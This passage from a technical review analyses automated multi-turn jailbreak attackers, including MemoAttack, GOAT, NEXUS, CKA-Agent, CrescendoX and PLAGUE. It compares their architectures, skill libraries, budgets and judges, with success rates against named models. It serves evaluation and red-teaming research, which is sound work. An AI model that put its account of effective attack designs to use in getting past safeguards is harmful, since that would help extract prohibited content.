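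The two versions without a library scored 56% and 36%, so they must have differed in some other way. Possibly the first could diagnose failures and revise its plans, while the second ran a search with nothing to recombine. The library would then add about 30 points for an attacker with no other way to recover from failures, but only 10 for one that reflects on them, and even those 10 may come from the additional search.

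The choice of planner had a larger effect than the smaller of these figures. Mastermind succeeded on about 65% of requests against GPT-5 with DeepSeek-V3 as the planner, and around 30% with Llama 3.3 70B. Good notes evidently don't compensate for a planner that uses them poorly.

### MemoAttack: skills on probation

A library that only grows will collect lucky successes along with useful lessons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind MT-JailBench, designed MemoAttack to address this problem in *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking*. MemoAttack improves single prompts through a tree search like TAP's and never holds a multi-turn conversation with the target, but its way of managing stored text could still apply to multi-turn attacks.

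Each stored skill includes an explanation of why it should work, guidance for using it, past examples and a record of its results. The attacker model reads the guidance and a few examples, while a separate controller keeps the statistics. At each step, the controller chooses between reusing a skill, adapting one and inventing a new one. Every skill then passes through a lifecycle:

- a new skill starts as a candidate on probation;
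- it becomes active if it produces enough progress or successes;
- an active skill retires when its results decline, but the controller still tries it occasionally and can bring it back;
- a candidate or retired skill that keeps failing is eliminated, and the program eventually deletes it to free space.

The controller must balance skills that have worked before against skills it has barely tried. It uses Thompson sampling, which represents the uncertainty about each skill as a probability distribution, draws a random number from each distribution and favours the highest draws. For skill $m$, let $a_m$ be a draw for how often it makes progress and $b_m$ a draw for how often it leads to final success. The controller ranks skills by

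$$U(m) = w_1 a_m + w_2 b_m + B(m),$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are fixed weights and $B(m)$ adjusts for how well the skill fits the situation, how recently the attacker used it and whether it has retired.

A simplified case with one success rate per skill shows how probation gives new skills frequent trials but soon stops spending attempts on bad ones. Suppose an established skill has succeeded in 6 of 10 uses. If every rate was equally likely beforehand, its success rate now has the distribution $\text{Beta}(7,5)$, with a mean of $7/12$. A new skill starts with the uniform distribution $\text{Beta}(1,1)$, and its draw exceeds the established skill's with probability $1 - 7/12$, or about 42%. After five failures and no successes, the new skill's distribution is $\text{Beta}(1,6)$, and that probability falls to about 2%.

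Zhang and colleagues ran the ablation on 150 requests from AdvBench, an older public collection, with Qwen3.5 as the target. They counted every prompt the attacker wrote as an attempt, including those the program filtered out before sending, and allowed at most 80 attempts per request.

| Version of MemoAttack | Success rate (%) | Average attempts per success |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole system | 93.3 | 12.1 |
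| No new or adapted skills | 86.0 | 19.5 |
| No lifecycle | 82.0 | 21.2 |
| Random choice of skills | 78.7 | 26.0 |
| No memory | 72.0 | 25.4 |

This is the strongest evidence in any of these systems that stored text helps. The full system succeeded on 34 requests that the version without memory failed, and failed on only two that the version without memory solved. Most of the benefit depends on selecting the right skills. An attacker that drew skills at random solved 118 requests, ten more than the one with no memory, and needed slightly more attempts per success.

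Zhang and colleagues justify retiring skills partly on the grounds that tactics go stale as conditions change, but the target stayed the same throughout their test. The 11-point loss without the lifecycle therefore reflects the value of removing weak skills, and does not show how well the attacker would perform against an updated model.

In logs from 232 requests, the program registered 732 skills, promoted 80 candidates to active use and rejected 354. The attacker used 730 skills, 534 of them only once. One family, consisting of a skill from the warm-up and its adapted descendants, received credit for 169 of the 294 recorded successes, more than half.

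### Learning by training: SEMA, TROJail and MTSA

Systems that change the weights have no library to search. They look for weights that earn a high average reward over many requests $x$ and the attacks $\tau$ that the model produces for them:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim A_\theta(x)}\,[R(\tau, x)].$$

SEMA applies this to fixed scripts and TROJail to live conversations. MTSA, a training method from 2025, first teaches the attacker to reason about its next message, then trains the attacker and target against each other so that both improve. With such a target, a text library could fill with lessons that no longer work, whereas MTSA's attacker keeps adapting as the target changes.

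In reinforcement learning, failed attacks also change the attacker, making it less likely to send similar messages. By contrast, PLAGUE and Mastermind store only successful strategies, and GALA draws its long-term tactics only from successes. Among the text-based systems, MemoAttack comes closest to learning from failure in this way, because each time a skill fails, it becomes less likely to be selected.

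Training does not guarantee a strong attacker, as the weaker variants of SEMA showed. A bad reward affects the whole model, so the error cannot be removed by deleting one faulty entry, as it could be from a stored memory.

### Results that depend on the order of requests

A success rate normally counts each request as a separate trial. The trials are not independent if the attacker learns during the test, because its result on the fiftieth request then depends on the previous 49. PLAGUE, GALA and MemoAttack all learn this way.

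When an attacker learns across conversations, the length of the test affects its score. Suppose its chance of success climbs steadily from 60% to 90% over 100 requests and stays there. It will average about 67.5% on a test of 50 requests, 75% on 100 and 82.5% on 200. The attacker and target are the same in each case, but the gaps between these scores could easily be mistaken for a real difference between two methods.

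The order of the requests also matters, because a strategy that succeeds early in the test may work on many similar requests that follow. Ordinary standard errors are calculated as if the requests were independent, so they can make the results look more certain than they are. Repeating the test with the requests in different orders would show how much the score varies.

MemoAttack provides the most detailed record of learning over time. In a run of 400 requests against Qwen3.5, the average number of attempts fell from 19.7 over the first 50 requests to 10.9 over the last 50. Zhang and colleagues had shuffled the requests beforehand, so the later ones were probably not much easier by chance. However, they used only one order and do not show how the number of attempts changed over the run for an attacker without memory.

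That run used 400 requests, but the set-up reserves only 300 for testing. If the other 100 came from the warm-up pool, or if some requests appeared twice, the attacker would have already encountered them. AdvBench also contains many near-duplicates, which would make later requests easier for any attacker that remembers earlier ones. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from familiarity with particular requests.

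AutoDAN-Turbo freezes its library before the final evaluation, which removes the order effect. But by then it has made five learning passes over the same 400 HarmBench requests, so it is tested on requests it has already learned from. Removing that familiarity requires a separate set of requests. Mastermind uses a separate set of 200, so its test is cleaner.

### Warm-up attacks outside the query budget

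Learning in advance costs messages that a per-request budget doesn't include. If an attacker spends $W$ attempts on warm-up and then an average of $c$ per request, its real cost over $n$ requests is

$$C(n) = \frac{W}{n} + c$$

per request. Compared with an attacker that has no memory and spends $c_0$ per request, the warm-up pays for itself after $n^* = W/(c_0 - c)$ requests.

MemoAttack's warm-up took 1,145 attempts. On Qwen3.5, the full system then averaged 16.6 attempts per request, compared with 40.7 for the version without memory, counting each failure as the full 80 attempts. By these figures, the warm-up reduces the total number of attempts after about 48 requests ($1145/24.1$). Zhang and colleagues report the warm-up separately from their main efficiency figures and show its share of all attempts falling from 53.7% after 50 requests to 16.8% after 400. The warm-up makes sense for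 a red team with hundreds of requests to test, but someone who wants one prohibited answer would do better without it, unless another person has already built and shared the library.

AutoDAN-Turbo took far more messages to learn. It made five passes over 400 requests with up to 150 tries at each, which allows up to 300,000 messages to the target, although successful attacks stopped early. In the final test, it needed an average of 6.7 messages per success, compared with about 52 for PAIR and TAP, but that 87% reduction excludes the messages used to build the library. The comparison of success rates is fairer, because Liu and colleagues gave the other methods the same total number of iterations as AutoDAN-Turbo.

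PLAGUE learns during the test, without a separate warm-up, and can send the target no more than six messages per attempt, so its budget already includes the messages it learns from. Mastermind's ten-turn limit leaves out its exploration on the sandbox model. Those messages never reach the eventual target, which matters if the target's owner might notice and block a persistent attacker, but generating them still costs money. The same is true of the practice conversations used to train an attacker such as SEMA.

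### Transfer to new targets and new requests

High success on a new target doesn't by itself show that old lessons transferred, because the attacker might have done as well without them. Mastermind, for example, learned its strategies on Llama 3.3 70B, then succeeded on 95% of HarmBench requests against Qwen 2.5 72B and 93% against GPT-4o. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the strategies transfer. X-Teaming, which had no library of learned strategies, scored 74% and 81% on the same two models.

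Mastermind's lead over X-Teaming is more informative than the raw rate. The lead was 13 points on the sandbox model and averaged 17 points on the other 14 targets, so it didn't shrink on unfamiliar models, as it would have if the strategies had worked only on Llama. But the lead also includes the effect of Mastermind's planner and controller. Only the GPT-5 ablation directly tests the library on a new target, and it gives conflicting estimates of 10 and 30 points.

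In AutoDAN-Turbo, Gemma-7B did between 0 and 9.9 points worse, depending on the target, when it attacked with the library Llama-2-7B had built instead of its own. The average loss over seven targets was 3.6 points. The borrowed library had 21 strategies, while Gemma's own had 73. This could mean that the strategies transfer well, or that the attacker doesn't depend much on which strategies it has. Without a run on an empty library, we can't tell which.

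Zhang and colleagues did not test whether MemoAttack's skills transfer to other targets, and they warn that transfer could be harmful if a skill depends on behavior specific to one model. The skill's statistics would then be especially misleading, because the controller would start by assigning high confidence to whatever had worked on the old target.

Transfer to new requests depends on how the system searches its library. AutoDAN-Turbo looks for similar replies from the target, so a strategy learned from a request about fraud can be reused for one about weapons if the target refuses both in the same way. Liu and colleagues tested its library on requests from outside HarmBench, and success fell by less than 4%. PLAGUE looks for similar requests and retrieves the exact questions that worked before. This should help most when the new request closely resembles an old one. *PLAGUE* gives the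 example of two requests for persuasive articles that deny or distort historical events.

Trained attackers face the same issue, as SEMA-Auto's test on mostly familiar requests showed. Researchers could separate general lessons from memories of similar cases by holding out whole categories of requests, for instance by letting an attacker learn only from cybercrime requests and testing it only on harassment. If a library still helped, its lessons would have to be about the target's behaviour rather than the subject of the request.

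## Knowledge from outside the attack

A learning attacker rarely starts from nothing. PLAGUE's library opens with strategies that people wrote, and AutoDAN-Turbo's designers added some to its library. Neither attacker learned this material from its own attacks, which makes it external knowledge. If $E$ stands for such material, the attacker's rule becomes

$$q_t = A_\theta\bigl(x,\; M_{t-1},\; g(L, x, M_{t-1}),\; E\bigr).$$

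$E$ differs from the memory $M$ and the learned library $L$ in the source of its material. A strategy that a person wrote is external whether the program keeps it in the attacker's instructions, a searchable library or the attacker's training examples.

### Persuasion and subject matter

The party guest could bring two kinds of outside knowledge. He could use a handbook on interviewing to get reluctant people to talk, and it would be just as useful for finding out about a birthday present. He could use a film guide to look up which films last under two hours and feature something green, which would help him interpret the clues but not obtain them.

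An attacker's outside knowledge can be about how to persuade a model or about the subject of the request. Without subject knowledge, an attacker may ask the wrong questions or accept a wrong answer. The outside material in Crescendo, GOAT and PLAGUE is all about persuasion.

### The Scale AI dialogues

People were the first source of multi-turn strategies. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red teamers at the data company Scale AI attacked four defended versions of Llama-3-8B. Up to three people worked independently on each of 240 HarmBench requests, for at most 30 minutes per person. Human reviewers and a GPT-4o classifier then checked the successes.

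On three of the defences, the red teamers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 points higher than the combined rate of six automated attacks. The automated attacks had only one turn, while the red teamers could send as many messages as time allowed, so the gap doesn't show that human tactics beat automated ones under equal conditions.

The team released 537 successful conversations, without the targets' replies. The red teamers labelled each conversation with one of seven tactics and commented on their choices. The list of tactics came from dozens of commercial projects.

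In a separate test, red teamers with no technical background in biosecurity attacked a model that had undergone unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, in this case about biology. They struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers lifted the time limit. Their success rate was still lower than the rate for any HarmBench defence. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers may need expertise to recover highly technical knowledge. But the unlearning may also have left the model with less to reveal, and the study had no group of experts for comparison.

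They proposed that others use the dialogues to train or evaluate automated attackers. Later work on such attackers also cites the dialogues as evidence. The GOAT paper cites the study as a reason to automate whole conversations, but credits other work for its strategies. The 2026 review by Li and colleagues includes the dialogues among its 45 attack methods, as an example of people exploring several lines of conversation.

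### GOAT: a fixed list of strategies

*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attacker from Meta whose instructions describe seven strategies, which the designers took from human testing and published research. Some strategies control the wording of the target's reply, some mix the prohibited request with harmless ones, and others set the request in fiction. The attacker is a general-purpose model trained to be helpful even with harmful requests, and it has no special training in red teaming.

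Before each message, the attacker writes an observation about the last reply, a thought about its progress and a choice of strategy. It can combine strategies or switch between them. A tester can add a new strategy by describing it in plain language.

GOAT reached an ASR@10 of 97% against Llama 3.1 8B and 88% against GPT-4-Turbo on the 100 JailbreakBench requests, with at most five turns per conversation. It beat Crescendo on all five targets when both used the same attacker model. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the list, because Crescendo's attacker also reads human-written examples and the two methods prompt their attackers to reason differently. The five-turn limit also favours GOAT, since Crescendo escalates slowly. The main results include no run of GOAT without the list.

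In successful conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker overwhelmingly opened with a hypothetical scenario, but varied its choices from the list of strategies more by the last turn. These counts leave out failed conversations, so they can't show which strategies work best.

*PLAGUE* reports that hiding the earlier conversation from GOAT's attacker had a negligible effect on its performance. GOAT's success therefore probably comes more from the list and the attacker model's own ability than from memory.

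### NEXUS: a network of topics

ActorAttack builds its conversations from people, books and movements related to the request. *NEXUS* (Rafiei Asl, Narula and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger network. To build it, the attacker model, GPT-4o, lists related topics, writes short scenarios for each and links them to entities such as people, equipment and regulations. Each path through the network yields a chain of questions.

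A simulator then tries the chains on a model standing in for the target. It rewrites weak questions and drops chains that make little progress or ask for information the model lacks. In the real attack, the program starts with the best chain and moves to another if that one fails.

The designers chose the entity classes in advance, so those classes are external knowledge. GPT-4o generates the rest of the network from what it learned in training, and the procedure doesn't search documents or databases. One ablation replaced the network with a simpler generator of question chains, and another removed the simulator. The table gives success rates as percentages.

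| Target | Full NEXUS | Simpler generator | No simulator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.5 | 78.3 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 79.9 | 75.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.6 | 53.6 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.4 | 76.5 | 74.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.4 | 80.2 | 78.4 |

Replacing the network lowered performance by 13 to 22 points. Both versions could draw on the same model's knowledge, so this drop measures the value of organising that knowledge, not the value of an outside source. The simpler generator may also have given the attacker fewer chains to try if one failed. Removing the simulator caused a larger drop on every target, which suggests that rehearsal matters at least as much as the network.

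### Trojan Knowledge: the target as the expert

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that measured the effective horizon, studied in *The Trojan Knowledge* how an attacker can make up for a lack of subject knowledge. Some earlier attacks split a request into harmless-looking questions before the conversation began. The team points out that choosing the right questions takes subject knowledge, and that an attacker who has enough of it hardly needs the answer.

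The attacker, CKA-Agent, uses the target's answers to choose its next question. It explores several lines of questioning as a tree and switches to another when one fails. Finally, the attacker model combines the answers into one text, which the judge scores. In the party example, the guest would work out the title himself, and the judge would read his conclusion instead of the assistant's replies.

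CKA-Agent fully succeeded on 96–98% of 126 HarmBench requests against each of four targets, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the attacker model writes the final text, some of that success could come from its existing knowledge. When Wei and colleagues had the attacker model answer without any target, it fully met 98 of the 126 requests (78%). The complete system met another 26 or 27 requests, depending on the target, and failed on two or three that the attacker had met alone.

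The benefit of questioning the target is therefore visible in only about a fifth of the requests. Another attack, which used a fixed set of questions and the same attacker model, scored 76–82%, roughly what that model could achieve alone. High success rates in this kind of test are weak evidence that the target supplied any information the attacker model lacked.

The target's knowledge may not account for all of the extra fifth, because an attacker answering alone also loses the tree search, with its intermediate questions and further tries. A better control would keep the search but have the attacker model answer its own questions. The requests it solved this way would show the benefit of working step by step, and the remaining gap would be a fairer measure of what the target supplied.

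### The boundary with memory

Despite its name, Trojan Knowledge relies on memory more than on external knowledge. The attacker collects the target's answers during the attack and keeps them for later questions about the same request. It does so even in CKA-Agent's standard version, which asks the target its questions in separate sessions.

When people start a strategy library and an attacker extends it, each entry has to be classified separately. PLAGUE's first two strategies, supplied by people, are external knowledge. The successful conversations it adds are persistent learning, even if one of the original strategies inspired them. The first request in a test can draw only on the human entries, and the share of learned entries grows after that.

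PLAGUE's ablation added the whole library at once, so it doesn't separate the effects of the two sources. GOAT served as the final stage in every version, so the attacker already had a human-written list before it received the library.

Labels can also be misleading about where an attack's knowledge came from. The comparison table in *PLAGUE* lists an external knowledge base for GOAT and PLAGUE but not for Crescendo, even though people wrote the examples that Crescendo's attacker reads. Mastermind's "knowledge repository" is persistent learning rather than external knowledge, because the attacker distilled it from its own successes. It would be external knowledge for a different attacker that borrowed it.

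Facts that the attacker model recalls from its training are the hardest to classify. Treating them as part of the model is more useful than counting them as external, since researchers can't remove them without changing the model. Read literally, the definition would make them external because they didn't come from the attacker's own attacks, but then every attacker would have external knowledge. Extra training on the Scale AI dialogues would count as external, because the designers could leave it out and compare the results.

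An attacker model trained on recent web text may have learned GOAT's strategies from it, so the model may still use them after the list of strategies is removed from its instructions. If removing the list has little effect, that could mean either that the strategies are of little use or that the model had already learned them.

### Do human lists help or confine the search?

Li and colleagues, who built Mastermind, argue that human-designed strategies restrict an attacker to patterns people have already thought of. In contrast, *PLAGUE* argues that human strategies supply most of the benefit in AutoDAN-Turbo.

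The main experiments on GOAT, NEXUS and PLAGUE don't isolate the effect of human-written material, because they never run the same multi-turn attacker with and without it. Wider comparisons don't isolate the effect of outside knowledge either. The 2026 review records memory, tool use and human participation as separate attributes of an attack, but not outside knowledge. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues includes human examples in its general strategy module.

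The closest evidence comes from single-turn attacks. PAIR did worse without its example prompts, and human strategies still added a few points to AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate after its own search had stopped making progress. The search had evidently missed something in those strategies, but the gains are too small to show that people supply most of the benefit.

There is also little evidence that lists limit the search. Mastermind beats X-Teaming, which Li and colleagues describe as limited by human ideas such as role-play, but the two systems differ in many other ways. In one of Mastermind's examples, the planner retrieves a learned strategy based on a fictional crisis and has the attacker adopt a professional persona. GOAT's human-written list already included fictional scenarios and personas. This example shows that an attacker without a list can arrive at familiar ideas, though one example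 can't show that Mastermind only rediscovers old ones. Mastermind's models had also learned from human writing, so human ideas still influenced its strategies.

Rafiei Asl and colleagues score diversity by how much successful conversations differ in meaning, and NEXUS scores higher than its competitors. This doesn't show that NEXUS found new tactics, because an attacker that applied one old tactic to many topics could also score well. People could test for new tactics by comparing learned strategies with published ones without knowing which attacker had produced them.

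Another possible weakness of a published list is that developers can train against it. In PLAGUE's tests, GOAT had a higher StrongREJECT score than Crescendo on four of five targets, but on Claude Opus 4.1 it scored only 0.22 against Crescendo's 0.48. *PLAGUE* suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model on GOAT's conversations or strategies. This is a guess, and Crescendo was also public, so training on published attacks should have weakened both.

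Whether it matters that an attacker is confined to a fixed list of strategies depends on its purpose. Pavlova and colleagues intend GOAT to test known risks at scale so that human testers are free to look for new ones. A fixed list suits that job, but a model that withstands every strategy on the list may still fail against a new one.

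## What controlled comparisons show about each component

An attack that succeeds on 20% of its attempts will succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 67% of the time, because $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$. Many of the components also give an attacker more attempts. A planner with several plans can start again with the next one, and backtracking lets the attacker retry the same turn. If a new design makes five attempts per request and its baseline makes one, the new design can more than triple the measured success rate even if none of its components makes an individual attempt more likely to succeed.

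For a benchmark average, 67% is the upper limit, and it applies only if all requests are equally hard. The beta-binomial model in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* describes the spread of difficulty with two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and gives

$$\text{ASR@}N = 1 - \prod_{i=0}^{N-1}\frac{\beta+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 1$, which lie in the range the paper found for common attacks, one attempt succeeds on 20% of requests and five attempts on 41%. For large $N$, the share of requests that still fail after $N$ attempts shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, so halving that share takes 16 times as many attempts.

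The ranking of attacks with different values of $\alpha$ can reverse as the budget grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes a request's text did worse than ADV-LLM, a more elaborate single-turn attack, with one attempt but better with 15. A comparison at one budget therefore doesn't show which attack is better at another.

### The resampling objection

*Multi-turn jailbreaks are simpler than they seem* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025; not the Chain of Attack team) applies this suspicion to the whole field. Novikova and colleagues summarise its argument as saying that repeated sampling may largely explain why multi-turn jailbreaks work. If so, an attacker could do about as well by sending many separate single messages.

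Novikova and colleagues reply that they gave every method the same number of messages per run, and that one run of their R³ attacker still beat five runs of any competitor on some targets. They accept that about half of R³'s messages are retries, but consider this part of how it works, not a weakness. They also report that versions of R³ with the same retry budget performed very differently depending on what the attacker stored in memory. They put this gap at 20 points, although the averages they report are only 15 points apart.

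These replies show that some retries are more useful than others. Every attack in the comparison was multi-turn, so the replies don't show whether the retries need to form a conversation. Novikova and colleagues leave a comparison with single-turn sampling at the same budget to future work.

The persistence test by Li and colleagues comes closer, since rewording a refused request added far less than gradual escalation did. But each refusal stayed in the conversation history and could make the next one more likely, whereas independent sampling would start a new conversation for each attempt.

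*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreak prompts, reports that multi-turn conversations succeeded more often than single prompts written by ADV-LLM for the same harmful goals. Each had one attempt, but a conversation contained two to six messages, while ADV-LLM had only one. The prompts also came from different sources, so the result can't show how much of the gap comes from having several turns.

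*David vs. Goliath* (2026) makes a closer comparison in a different setting, where one AI agent learns to get past the guardrails of another. Extra turns added little, at least in this setting. On the hardest tasks, the peak success rate during training was 73.1% for an attacker limited to a single message and 77.4% for one with up to three turns. The single-turn attacker was allowed much longer messages but converged on prompts of about 70 tokens.

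A single technique can also produce the average advantage of multi-turn attacks. *APort Vault* (2026) tested AI agents that authorise payments and counted transfers that should not have gone through. For attacks using forged receipts, the count rose from 1 in 2,184 single-turn tests to 112 in 2,183 multi-turn tests. For false claims of authority, it rose only from 5 in 18,885 to 13 in 17,666, and the other categories barely changed. The test covers one domain and measures completed transfers rather than harmful text.

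Together, these results neither support the resampling objection as a general explanation nor refute it. The missing comparison would have one attacker model either build a single conversation or start a new one with each message, with the same number of messages and the same feedback in both conditions.

### Tighter budgets in MT-JailBench

In MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues tested five multi-turn attacks under a common budget, using the same attacker model (Qwen2.5-32B) and the same 159 HarmBench requests. Each attack ran first with up to 50 messages and settings based on its original paper, then with tighter limits of ten messages, three retries per turn and no restarts.

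Each attack came with its own judge. Zhang and colleagues also recalculated the success rates by counting only replies that three judges all accepted. The table gives the results against GPT-4o in per cent.

| Attack | 50 messages, own judge | 10 messages, own judge | 50 messages, all three judges | 10 messages, all three judges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
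| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 |
| FITD | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| ActorAttack | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |

Cutting the budget from 50 messages to ten lowered ActorAttack's success rate more than any other attack's, from 64.8% to 30.8%. The larger budget let it try five actors, each with its own chain of questions, instead of one. If all requests were equally hard, five independent attempts, each with a 30.8% chance of success, would succeed at least once on 84% of requests. That is higher than 64.8%, so the extra attempts could explain the whole difference, even if none of the added actors was a better starting point than the first.

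Crescendo scored five points higher with the smaller budget. A smaller budget can't make the attack stronger, so the rise indicates how much results can vary between runs. Crescendo also makes little use of extra messages in this benchmark, because it retries a turn only after an outright refusal and never starts over.

### The effect of the judge

Requiring all three judges to agree changed the ranking more than the budget did. FITD's success rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6% on GPT-4o, and by 59 to 69 points on each of the four targets. FITD's own judge gave yes-or-no verdicts and was far more lenient than the judge with a 5-point scale that Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming used. On FITD's conversations, even Chain of Attack's lenient judge counted fewer than half as many successes as FITD's own. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed for one attack can overfit to that attack.

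The 17.6% figure may understate what FITD could do under a stricter standard. An attack that stops when its own judge reports success may leave much of its budget unused, even if further attempts might have satisfied a stricter judge. Agreement among the three judges is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all three are GPT-4o with different instructions and could share the same mistakes.

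Even a single judge can score the same reply differently on a second pass. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng and colleagues rescored the replies at which Crescendo and X-Teaming had stopped, using the same judge for each attack. Crescendo's judge accepted 82.8% of its replies again, and X-Teaming's accepted 92.0%. Of the replies that Crescendo's judge rejected the second time, 71.0% scored 0 out of 100, so most of them were not near the threshold.

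The chance of a false success also grows with the number of replies judged. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of harmless replies, independently each time. If an attack gets ten replies per request and never succeeds, the judge will still count it as successful on $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, of requests. A larger reply budget can therefore raise the measured success rate through judge errors as well as real successes.

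The rule for combining scores across turns has a similar effect. Feng and colleagues usually judge only the last reply, but they also report how often any of the first ten replies succeeded. On HarmBench, GOAT averaged 17.6% across five targets under the last-reply rule and 63.0% under the any-reply rule. Crescendo rose from 42.8% to 47.9%, so which attack looks stronger depends on the rule. GOAT keeps sending messages until its budget runs out, while Crescendo stops when its judge reports success.

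Both rules are defensible. If a model gives dangerous information on the fourth turn, refusing on the tenth doesn't undo the harm. But Feng and colleagues argue that an attack with $N$ scored turns should be compared with $N$ attempts by a single-turn attack, since each turn is another chance to succeed.

### Rankings under common conditions

In a comparison using ten messages and three judges, Crescendo had the highest success rate on GPT-4o and both Llama-3 models, while X-Teaming had the highest on GPT-5, at 25.2% against 18.3% for the next-best method. Chain of Attack had the highest rate on GPT-4o under its original conditions but came third on that model in this comparison. Some of the advantage reported for newer methods therefore came from larger budgets and lenient judges.

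Crescendo's lead over X-Teaming is much less certain than its lead over the other three attacks. The 7.5-point gap on GPT-4o is about 1.4 standard errors if the runs were independent, and the 4.4-point gap on Llama-3-70B is smaller than the unexplained rise in Crescendo's own score. The strictest of the three judges also guided Crescendo and X-Teaming during their attacks, which may have helped both. Crescendo's original version used a different judge.

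### Swapping one module at a time

Zhang and colleagues then divided each attack into a prompt generator, which writes the next message; a refinement method, which rewrites a failed message; and a flow controller, which decides whether to continue or retry. Starting with Crescendo, they replaced its generator with those of the other attacks, kept the best one, and did the same for refinement and then for flow control. They tested every version on GPT-4o with up to 20 messages.

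Replacing Crescendo's own generator lowered success substantially, while changing the refinement method or flow controller had a more moderate effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that prompt generation accounts for most of the variation in performance.

However, their generator category is broad. Crescendo's generator includes worked examples written by people (external knowledge), a general strategy (a simple form of planning), and the ability to read the conversation before writing each message (within-conversation memory). Swapping the generator changes all three together, so the result suggests that the difference arises in the generator but doesn't show which component is responsible.

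Zhang and colleagues suggest that reading the conversation is important, since Crescendo and X-Teaming both write messages as they go and both did well. The other three generators write their questions beforehand. This is plausible, but the generators also differ in their instructions and examples. A direct test would run Crescendo's generator twice, once with the target's replies and once without.

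The researchers also had to simplify the parts to make them interchangeable. They reduced the ActorAttack generator to one actor and the X-Teaming generator to one strategy, and kept only one of FITD's two ways of rewriting a message. They replaced backtracking in Chain of Attack's flow controller with an ordinary retry, so the moderate effect of flow control is weak evidence about the effect of backtracking.

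The order of the swaps can also affect the result. Each refinement method was tested only with the generator that had performed best, and each flow controller only with the best generator and refinement method. A flow controller that suits prepared questions might look weak when paired with a generator that writes questions during the conversation. This step-by-step search can find a good combination, but it may miss a better one whose parts work well only together.

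### One strategy sampled repeatedly

X-Teaming prepares a list of strategies so that each attempt can differ from the last. Crescendo has one strategy, but the language model that carries it out can write a different conversation each time. Zhang and colleagues compared these two sources of variety by giving both generators X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. They ran each version up to 15 times and stopped testing a request once an attack on it succeeded.

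Crescendo's generator reached a high success rate within the first few runs. X-Teaming's generator improved more slowly as it worked through its list, but ended at a comparable level. Finding different ways to attack the same request therefore did not require an explicit list.

The two generators could have reached similar final rates without exploring equally widely, since both may eventually have succeeded on all but the hardest requests, and a strong generator would need less variety to do so. Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar the messages from different runs were, with higher scores meaning greater similarity. Against Llama-3-70B, the opening messages scored 0.784 for Crescendo and 0.756 for X-Teaming, so the list made the openings slightly more varied. Averaged over all turns, both scored 0.784. The conversations apparently started out different and became more similar as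 they approached the same prohibited request.

The speed of the early gains is more informative. A designer limited to two or three runs would do better with Crescendo's generator, because each of its runs is more likely to succeed. A longer list of strategies helps only if the attacker can send enough messages to try them.

### CrescendoX: recombining existing parts

Based on the module swaps, Zhang and colleagues combined Crescendo's generator with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. They tested the resulting attack, CrescendoX, on 21 target models with up to 20 messages per request and no restarts. It beat both source attacks on 19 of the models. On Llama 4 Scout, for example, it succeeded on 89.9% of requests, compared with 64.8% for Crescendo and 59.8% for X-Teaming. On Gemini 3 Pro, it beat Crescendo by one request.

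Averaged over all 21 targets, success was 71.1% for CrescendoX, 55.5% for Crescendo and 50.7% for X-Teaming. CrescendoX differs from X-Teaming only in its generator, which raised success by 20.4 points. It differs from Crescendo only in refinement and flow control, which together added 15.6 points. On this wider set of models, refinement and flow control, which Zhang and colleagues describe as having a moderate effect, contributed nearly as much as the generator.

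Some of the 15.6 points may come from CrescendoX sending more messages, even though both attacks have the same limit of 20. Crescendo's controller retries only when the judge gives the lowest score, which marks a refusal. CrescendoX uses the X-Teaming controller, which retries whenever a reply fails to beat the best score so far, so CrescendoX has more chances to reach the limit.

The two exceptions were Claude models. CrescendoX scored 24.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 18.2% on Claude Haiku 4.5, while Crescendo scored 30.8% and 21.4%. These differences amount to ten and five requests and could be due to chance. X-Teaming did much worse than either on the same models, scoring 3.1% and 0.6%. Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern on Claude Haiku 4.5 with their own implementations, where X-Teaming succeeded on none of the 159 HarmBench requests and Crescendo on 14.5%. Components that help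 against most models may not help against a particular developer's models.

### PLAGUE's stepwise ablation

The experiments in *PLAGUE* match the components in this report more closely. They start with GOAT and add backtracking, reflection, a planner and a library of successful strategies, in that order. Each version had two attempts at each of 200 HarmBench requests and could send the target up to six messages per attempt. A separate scorer chose the better attempt. The results are averages over three runs.

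The table gives the average StrongREJECT score next to the share of answers that a stricter yes-or-no judge accepted. Both run from 0 to 1.

| Version | o3: StrongREJECT | o3: yes or no | Claude Opus 4.1: StrongREJECT | Claude Opus 4.1: yes or no |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GOAT | 0.587 | 0.445 | 0.222 | 0.142 |
| with backtracking | 0.612 | 0.470 | 0.396 | 0.248 |
| and reflection | 0.761 | 0.590 | 0.402 | 0.257 |
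| and a planner | 0.773 | 0.582 | 0.431 | 0.310 |
| and the library | 0.814 | 0.662 | 0.465 | 0.318 |

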